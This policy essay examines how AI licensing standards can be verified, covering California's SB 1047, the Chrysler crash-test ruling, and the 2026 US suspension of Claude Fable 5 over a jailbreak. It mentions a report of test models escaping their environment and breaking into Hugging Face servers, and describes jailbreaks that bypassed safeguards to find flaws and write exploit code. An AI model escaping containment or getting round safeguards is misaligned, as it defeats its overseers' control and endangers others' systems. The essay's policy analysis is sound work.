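The committee was right that the determination worked as an exemption and that a developer without one could still proceed. But the rules for the safety plan gave the coalition a better argument. A developer that could not make the determination had to name, before training, the tests and results that would be enough to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. If no test could do that, the developer could not write an honest plan and so could not proceed this way either. How serious this problem was depended on how a court would interpret "reasonably," which the February bill did not define.

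In April the drafters renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption," as the marked-up text in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows, but kept the old test. By early June they had relaxed the test to reasonable assurance and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that some opponents claimed the bill would require developers to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called such confidence "virtually impossible." Brookings agreed, noting that the abilities of large language models are hard to bring out fully, but pointed out that the bill already explicitly disclaimed certainty when the Caltech letter appeared.

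Brookings was right about what the bill required. In the summer of 2024, the bill did not require developers to guarantee safety. The claim that it did had been closer to the truth in February, when the bill had no disclaimer to that effect, but even then "guarantee" was too strong. Brookings also corrected the claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee a misuse. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have counted.

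The disclaimer only partly answered the complaint, because it ruled out one level of proof without specifying what level would be enough. Financial auditors also work to a standard of reasonable assurance, which for them means a high but not absolute level of confidence. They have decades of practice and detailed rules about how many invoices to check. AI developers in 2024 had nothing similar. One company might have thought a month of testing was enough and another a year, and neither could have known whether a court would agree.

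In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), analyzing the bill, by then called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, removed the exemption. The committee agreed with critics of the February design that requiring developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing, and quoted the Chamber of Commerce to explain why. Its replacement test applied to every covered model and was based on whether the model posed an unreasonable risk rather than whether it had a dangerous ability. Developers could satisfy this test more easily because their safeguards counted.

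The June version also came closest to licensing. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a model. The auditor would then have had to answer the question that the developers said they could not answer.

The committee questioned whether developers could meet one of the bill's requirements. A developer remained responsible for altered copies of its model until someone had retrained one with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. For comparison, the committee cited leaked, unconfirmed figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI said that customers could begin to change a model's behavior with 50 to 100 examples. That is very roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the GPT-4 figure. A developer would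 have had to vouch for everything that outsiders could do with far more training than that, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible." Its amendments let a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

Legislators passed the final version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at the end of August. It replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favors the bill, explains this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. A court deciding whether a developer had met the standard would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

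This change moved attention from the model to the developer's conduct, and evidence about conduct is much easier to get. A company knows on release day how many testers it hired and whether it followed its own plan, even if it does not know what the model might do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, written in support of the bill, said nobody would have to "prove" anything. That was largely true, since the attorney general would have had to bring the case and could have sought fines only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings thought the change probably meant less rigor in safety and more legal certainty.

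One clause of the final bill, however, still prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and it did not mention care. On a literal reading, a developer could have taken every sensible precaution and still violated it. In practice, a court would probably have considered those precautions when deciding whether the risk was unreasonable. By August, the talk of guarantees was plainly wrong, but a developer still could not have been sure before release that it was complying.

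### The crash-test dummy

American courts have ruled on what requirements a safety test must meet before a government can enforce it. The leading case is *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in 1972.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to install protection that worked without any action by the passengers, which in practice meant airbags. A car would comply if the forces on a dummy's head and chest in a crash stayed below set limits. Chrysler, Ford and others objected that airbags were not ready. The court rejected this objection, holding that Congress had authorized the agency to demand technology that did not yet exist.

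The court struck down NHTSA's specifications for the crash-test dummy. The 1966 car safety law required standards to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms." The judges took "objective" to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that passing must depend on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. The specifications allowed the dummy's neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on its head, and they let the chest and head vary too. A carmaker could pass a car with one dummy that met the specifications, and the agency could then fail the same car with another.

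The agency had promised not to penalize a company if the difference in results came from the dummies. The court called this assurance illusory, because agency officials would decide where the difference came from. The judges held that the agency could require manufacturers to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. In a later case that Ford brought, the Sixth Circuit recalled that it had told the agency to make any new test specifications objective.

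Judge William Miller dissented in part. He argued that the law required the safety standard to be objective, but not every method for checking it, and that the industry could reasonably be asked to help improve the tests. He feared that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that promised to save many lives. NHTSA specified a better dummy in 1973, but carmakers did not have to put automatic protection in all new cars until the 1990 model year. Political fights caused much of that delay, though Miller had some reason to worry.

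The reasoning in *Chrysler* exposes a weakness in SB 1047, even though the case interprets one statute about cars and a legislature could write an AI law without the word "objective." Each developer would have written its own testing procedure, in enough detail for others to repeat it. Supporters saw this as useful flexibility, and the *Section-By-Section Summary* stresses that developers could choose their own methods. In the Sixth Circuit's terms, developers would have built both the safety device and the dummy used to test it. Two companies with different procedures could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model, even if both tests were repeatable.

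Results already vary between testers. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, while FAR.AI's toolkit found none. If a regulator fixed the list of attacks, every examiner would get nearly the same score, because models answer with some randomness but averages over thousands of prompts are stable. But developers could then train their models to resist only the listed attacks, and real attackers would use others. An AI test that satisfies *Chrysler* may therefore be a worse guide to danger than a few weeks of testing by talented attackers, even though nobody could reproduce their results exactly.

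### Duties that can be checked in advance

SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a safety plan, keep records of their tests, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut their models down. An inspector could have checked all of these by looking at documents and equipment. The bill would also have required developers to avoid an unreasonable risk that their models would contribute to a disaster, which no inspection could have verified.

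Inputs and scores on named tests are easier to verify than outcomes, mostly because they already exist when an official has to decide whether to grant a license. Inputs include the computation used in training, the hours spent on tests and the locks on the server room. Whether a model contributes to a disaster depends on what thousands of strangers do after its release. A legislature that wants a verifiable licensing standard therefore has a strong reason to define duties by inputs or measured capabilities.

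Aviation authorities do not require a measured failure rate for flight software, because nobody can run a flight computer for three billion hours. Instead, they check how engineers planned, reviewed and tested the code, and require more of these steps where a fault could bring down the aircraft. This has worked well, partly because engineers understand the code they are reviewing and have investigated many accidents. Nobody writes the internal workings of a large AI model or can fully understand them, so a careful process is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

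Capability standards also need more care than input standards. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. A rule can deal with this by specifying the effort. An inspector cannot verify that a model is unable to help a novice make a nerve agent, but can confirm that five chemists with 200 hours and permission to retrain the model did not get a working recipe from it. This is a weaker assurance, since someone who spends 2,000 hours may succeed.

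The serious objection to checkable standards is that they may measure the wrong thing, and it played a large part in the defeat of SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated September 29, 2024, California's governor, Newsom (2024), objected to one of the most verifiable parts of the bill, the threshold of computation and cost that determined which models it covered. He did not complain that developers would be unable to prove their models safe. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security." The bill would also apply strict rules to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

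The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made the same complaint in the spring, and the Assembly committee had partly agreed. The committee thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and that a model trained with a tenth as many might one day be dangerous. Its answer was that the agency could update the threshold if it became outdated. But the agency could not have changed the separate minimum training cost of $100 million, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted again.

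A developer can also follow a careful process and still release something dangerous. The drafters of the final bill evidently understood this, since they required each developer to estimate every year the risk that following its own safety plan would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. Input standards are a reasonable choice if the inputs usually lead to safety, but there is still little evidence on whether they do for frontier AI.

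Wiener replied, in a statement published by the California State Senate, that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that the governor had criticized and reserved the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so a company that follows its framework and reports honestly can release a dangerous model without breaking the law.

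## The United States in 2026: permission without a published standard

SB 1047 had to state its standard in writing, so anyone could dispute the wording. In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market for more than two weeks without publishing any standard that the models had failed to meet. Much of what the public knows about the episode comes from Anthropic, which made the models and wanted them back on sale.

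### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had called off the signing of an earlier version, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which test results made a model covered. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, let officials examine it for up to 30 days before any outside partner received it, and help officials choose those "trusted partners." The partners would use their early access to strengthen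 the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The threshold in this scheme determines which models the government wants to examine. The order contains no standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and it does not specify what officials may do if an examination worries them.

One clause of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, so an agency that could already stop a release still could, and developers had to consider that when deciding whether to volunteer. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" and warned of mandatory implications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators,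 raised the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department gave developers a strong reason to take part.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that Anthropic trusted to use it for cyber defense.

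On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit over the government's secrecy, alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this export-control power on an AI model.

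Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the letter did not explain the national security concern. According to the company, officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

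Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting that many weaker models, including its own and OpenAI's, could find the same flaws and that every one it tried could produce the same demonstration. It also disputed the principle, because it suspected that no company could yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. It had warned at launch that people would find some. Its strategy was to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to watch for attacks, and it stored customers' data for 30 days to do so. Anthropic argued that the same standard, if the government applied it to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments."

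Officials gave Axios a different account, which Transformer quoted. One said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a request to pause. If officials made one, the directive was less of a surprise than the June 12 statement suggests.

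The talks lasted about two weeks and also involved Amazon. On June 26, officials approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. They lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for signs of danger. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

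When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This remedy is odd because Anthropic had just listed Opus 4.8 among the models that could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the classifier made Fable 5 less useful and barely hindered attackers. The fix makes more sense if officials feared that the same technique, taken further, would bring out abilities that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic says the report contained no sign of this, and the government has not publicly explained what it feared.

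### Which standard did Fable 5 fail?

The government has not published the standard Fable 5 would have had to meet to stay on sale. The events are consistent with at least four standards, which would require very different things of developers.

| Possible standard | Could a developer meet it? | Could the developer check this before release? | Fit with events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can jailbreak the model at all | No | It could discover a failure but never prove a pass | Poor |
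| A jailbreak gives attackers little that they could not get from other tools | Probably | Partly, by comparing models | Poor, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| The model blocks the technique in the Amazon report | Yes | No, because it had not seen the technique | Good |
| The government has hardened its own systems | Not by changing the model | No | Good |

Anthropic's warning about halting all deployments assumes the first standard. That reading suits the company because it makes the directive look absurd. But none of the officials quoted in these accounts demanded perfect resistance, and the government did not go on to act as if it required it. Fable 5 returned although Anthropic still expected people to find jailbreaks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July although AISI had found universal jailbreaks for it. If one narrow jailbreak disqualified a model, a universal one surely should have.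 (OpenAI may have fixed the particular jailbreaks that AISI found, but neither company could rule out others.)

The second standard is the most sensible of the four, and Anthropic says it met it. If Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models are sound and the government applied this standard, the directive was a false refusal. Officials could reply that the few easy flaws in Amazon's report do not show how well the technique would work against harder targets. They would then be asking for an inability argument, which is difficult to produce over a weekend.

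The third and fourth standards both fit the timing. Anthropic blocked the technique within 18 days, which is also roughly the "next few weeks" that the official gave for hardening the government's systems. A developer can do something to get its product back under the third standard, but under the fourth it can only wait, because the condition has nothing to do with how safe its model is. The government may have wanted both, or may have changed its mind during the talks.

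The standard was unstated but probably attainable, at least by the end. The government's requirements on June 30 were met, either by something Anthropic supplied or by the passage of time. On June 9, however, Anthropic had no way to determine whether its model would be allowed to stay on the market. Anthropic says that it, the US government, AISI and private groups had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, so it is not clear that more testing would have helped. A developer cannot verify that it meets an unstated standard, even if officials know exactly what they want. Unlike proving that a model can never do harm, solving this problem requires no research, only that someone write the standard down.

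Anthropic's June proposal for a severity scale would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A government could announce that it will step in above a certain score, but it would still have to choose that score, and the first criterion would shift over time. As freely available models improve, any given jailbreak offers less beyond existing tools and scores lower, so a model could give attackers more help without crossing the threshold.

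This account depends heavily on Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong incentive to present the jailbreak as trivial. The description of the letter, the tests of weaker models and the 99 percent figure all come from the company. So does the report that the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." CAISI could settle whether it agreed by publishing its results, but *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) found in November that the center had stopped making its research public. Anthropic's account has some credibility because Amazon and the government were in a position to contradict it, but it is still one side's version of a dispute, and the other side has said little on the record.

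### The case for the directive

The government did face a real danger. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, so anyone who fully bypassed them would have had one of the best hacking tools in the world. In the same summer, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That failure was different because nobody had jailbroken the models, but it makes it harder to dismiss the officials' fears about what AI could do to computer networks.

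The risk was also urgent. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials who had just learned of a jailbreak could not know in a few hours whether it was minor or the first sign of something worse. Waiting to find out might have given attackers time to break into systems and stay there, whereas a mistaken suspension would mean a few weeks of lost sales and a lot of irritated customers. When the possible harms are that unequal, it can be reasonable to suspend a product before investigating.

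Congress had passed no law for this situation. Export controls are a poor fit for a fault that an American user could exploit as easily as a foreign one, but they were available and took effect at once. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

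This is a good case for acting on June 12 but a weaker one for how the government acted. Officials could have kept the jailbreak from the public and still told Anthropic in writing exactly what worried them, since Anthropic already had the model and was the only party able to repair it. The need for speed also faded after the first few days. The government had time during the talks to say what a developer in Anthropic's position must do, and several more weeks before its own August deadline for the testing framework.

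Some critics doubt that safety was the motive. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic before, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the measure was meant to improve safety or to punish a company the administration disliked. Without a stated standard, outsiders have little basis for judging which it was.

### GPT-5.6 and a rulebook for insiders

Within weeks, the government turned to OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had vetted, as Sobhan (2026) reported on July 1 in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI had negotiated a private agreement in late June to do so. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9 after working with the government, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

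The government did not need an export-control directive this time. If the official who spoke to Axios was right, Anthropic had refused a request to hold back its models and then lost them for 18 days, and OpenAI accepted a similar request during that time. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to start slowly, but a company that had just seen this happen to a competitor would probably hesitate to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's framework "voluntary" in name only. That seems right for the largest developers, at least while they expect the government to use its export powers again.

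On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials reviewed the finished version with a group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation still did not know what it contained. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relayed critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

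The secrecy affects smaller developers and customers more than the participating companies. A participating company may well know whether its model is covered and what the reviewers look for, in which case the three or four firms that matter most could verify whether they meet the standard. A smaller developer cannot find out whether its next model will cross the line, so it cannot plan for the review or decide to stay below the threshold. Customers know even less. CBS News reported that, as of September 10, the framework was still unpublished, and neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and found the process "productive," but outsiders could not learn what Astra had been measured against.

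The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that existing government-funded research centers, which are independent and have no stake in any developer, check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

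The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody yet has a finished safety standard for the government to conceal, just as aviation regulators needed decades of accidents and research before they knew what to require. In the meantime, it says, the reviews give the government advance notice of new cyber abilities, and there are good reasons to keep that knowledge private.

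This may accurately describe the purpose of the reviews. If so, nobody should treat a completed review as evidence that a model is safe. The argument is a better reason to hide the test questions and results, which could help attackers, than to hide the procedure. A government can publish who must apply, how long officials have to answer and what happens if they object, without revealing any software flaws. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an essay in Homeland Security News Wire, similarly proposed narrow restrictions on dangerous details instead of secrecy about the whole process.

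Protect Democracy requested the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, and sued on September 1. The government answered on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it found and withheld. One was the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relied partly on an exemption for classified information, although an official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified.

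The index also shows that when the government was asked for the legal authority behind the framework, it pointed to a draft of an executive order from May, which it also withheld. Another 28 of the records are messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared to receive a model before its release. The earliest is dated June 25, more than a month before the framework, so officials were deciding who could use new models before they had finished writing down how they would decide. The messages might be harmless, since the government says it drew the names from the companies' own confidential customer lists. But a business that wanted early access and did not get it has no published criteria to appeal to.

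### Promises to self-police

The administration's next step was an agreement with AI companies that did not involve government permission. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and a board committee to receive the reports.

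Companies can do all of this, and an inspector could easily confirm that an auditor exists. In that respect the Joint Commitment avoids the faults of the June directive. But it sets no level of safety, and no company loses permission to release a model if its auditor is dissatisfied. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded, and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

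On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. The announcement did not specify who would write the standards. If each company writes its own, as developers would have done under SB 1047, an auditor can report only whether the company followed its own rules.

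The accord leaves the June arrangements in place. The framework remains unpublished, and the executive order did not change the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5. In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had carried out the June order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A developer that had learned what the government expected from meetings with Cairncross's office would have to find out again from his successor, Kirsten Davies.

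## What such standards do to the regulator's discretion

Discretion is officials' freedom to grant or refuse a license when the written standard does not decide the case. Officials had wide discretion in June 2026 because they had published no standard for Claude Fable 5 to meet. A published standard that no developer can meet may leave them with just as much, since they must either refuse everyone or choose among applicants on some other basis.

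### Permission by waiver

The argument that an impossible standard hands power to officials has five steps.

1. No applicant meets the written standard.
2. Any release therefore depends on a waiver, meaning that the regulator lets a developer go ahead without meeting the standard, either openly or by not enforcing it.
3. The standard contains no rule about who gets a waiver, so the regulator's own judgment decides.
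4. Developers cannot predict that judgment, and courts can do little to review it.
5. Officials can then favor friends, punish critics or serve the companies they should be regulating.

The same argument applies when a model might meet the standard but the applicant cannot prove it, as long as the applicant bears the burden of proof.

Much of this happened in American education. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required states to make every student proficient in reading and mathematics by the 2013–14 school year. No state was going to meet that target. In 2011 the Obama administration offered waivers to states that adopted certain policies Congress had never required, such as judging teachers partly by their students' progress, and more than 40 states accepted. Washington State lost its waiver in 2014 because its legislature would not make schools use state test scores to evaluate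 teachers, though the states that kept their waivers had not reached the target either.

This supports the claim that officials will replace an unreachable target with their own criteria, but it is weaker evidence of favoritism. The Education Department published its conditions, so governors could decide whether to comply, and it granted waivers to states run by both parties. In 2015 Congress dropped the target and barred the department from attaching such conditions.

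An AI regulator could publish its conditions too. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but contrasts a governance process with a "reservation of discretion." Under De Mooy's proposal, officials would publish the thresholds that trigger a review and set a maximum length for it. They would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, give written reasons, and let the developer appeal to a different authority. Export controls on encryption once worked somewhat like this. The government kept its assessment methods secret but published the key lengths it controlled, so companies could work out their obligations. A public log of waivers would also help, because outsiders could compare the developers who got one with those who did not.

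Some discretion is worth keeping, because a test chosen too early might stay in force for years after attackers had changed their methods. Guha and colleagues point out that officials already decide some kinds of license case by case, such as those for dealing with countries under sanctions. Discretion is more useful, though, if officials publish their reasons. Later applicants can learn from them, and after a dozen decisions the agency may have the beginnings of a standard.

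The American government has not done this. The June directive applied to one company, and as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Commerce then authorized release to specific trusted partners. Another developer could learn very little from that about its own chances. Officials also used their discretion to decide which models to review. The White House's framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). There may be good reasons for this, such as sparing small developers, but users can strip the safeguards from open models more easily than from any others. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things the public did not know.

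### Favoritism, retaliation and capture

The Center for American Progress describes how a president could abuse unpublished criteria. The Republican National Committee could get early access to a powerful model before an election while the Democratic National Committee did not. A president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand political changes to a model's answers. These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But about 100 organizations had early access to models by August, according to De Mooy, and the government had not published how it chose them.

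The suspicion of retaliation has more evidence behind it. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and the company had sued, calling the department's actions "arbitrary, capricious and an abuse of discretion" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

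On the other side, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which they would have had little reason to do if they had only wanted to hurt Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what would remove it and whether other models might face the same treatment. Without a published standard, even honest officials have trouble proving that they would have treated any other company the same way.

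Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. AI regulators are exposed to capture partly because most of the people who understand the technology work for the companies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, reports that the administration hired a person with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run the testing center CAISI, then dismissed that person within days. An agency that hires from the leading companies may share their outlook, but an agency that doesn't hire from them has to rely on what they tell it.

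Companies can also use a regulator against each other. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, noted that both the US and UK governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, but the US had it disabled within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. The complaint came from Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic, so sabotage was unlikely. But a competitor without such a stake could make the same complaint if no rule establishes how serious a jailbreak must be to justify disabling a model.

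Unequal treatment does not prove that a regulator has been captured. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, argued in a 2004 article, *Protection without Capture*, that even an unbiased regulator may end up protecting established firms because it is more certain about producers it already knows. Officials who have examined OpenAI's models for years may have good reason to trust its next one sooner than a newcomer's, but the newcomer still loses time.

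### How much a court can do

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that governs most federal agencies, American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or inadequately explained. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the highway safety agency had not given good enough reasons for dropping its requirement for automatic protection in cars, such as airbags, under the Reagan administration.

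Waivers are harder to challenge, particularly unofficial ones. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If a regulator quietly lets one AI company break an impossible rule, that company's competitors probably cannot get a court to intervene.

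Export controls leave even less room for review. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets people sue over arbitrary decisions. When several states tried to stop the federal government from moving files for 3D-printed guns to the Commerce Department's looser controls, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* that Congress had ruled out judicial review. The government has tried to widen such exemptions. In March 2025, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported on a State Department notice that treated trade measures as foreign affairs, and lawyers in the article expected the courts to ultimately decide how far that category extends.

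A company can still argue that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a decent basis for this claim against the June directive. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the directive to every foreign national. It is also doubtful that a person who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory was at least plausible.

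No court had settled the matter by the time the dispute ended. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed what War on the Rocks called the first legal challenge, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked a judge to vacate the order. Anthropic was negotiating with the government, as most companies would when the same officials will decide on their next product. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. A court would also have had difficulty judging whether the decision was reasonable, because the facts behind it were hard to establish. According to Tech Policy Press, a later single-source report suggested that officials had worried about a China-linked group getting access to Mythos, but Anthropic said that nobody had raised this with it.

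### The pull toward refusal

Officials with wide discretion may use it to refuse everything. Suppose a regulator believes there is a probability p that a model will cause serious harm. If it approves the model and the harm happens, it will receive an amount of blame B. It gets credit C for approving a useful product, and nobody notices if it refuses. A regulator that cared only about its reputation would approve when

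p × B < C

Suppose a model would bring society 100 units of benefit but might cause a 10,000-unit harm. Releasing it is worthwhile if the risk of that harm is below 1 in 100. But if the regulator would get 1 unit of credit for approving the model and 1,000 of blame if the harm occurred, it approves only when the risk is below 1 in 1,000. At a risk of 1 in 200, society expects to gain 50 units from release (100 minus 10,000/200), but the regulator expects to lose 4 (1 minus 1,000/200). It therefore refuses, which is a false refusal if the standard is that a model should do more good than harm.

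An impossible standard makes the problem worse because officials can approve a model only by waiving the tests. They are free to do this for any model, but they have a reason not to. If a model passes the tests and then causes harm, the official who approved it can point to the results, while an official who waived the tests has no such defense. If the waiver doubles the blame to 2,000 units, the regulator will approve a model only when the risk of harm is below 1 in 2,000.

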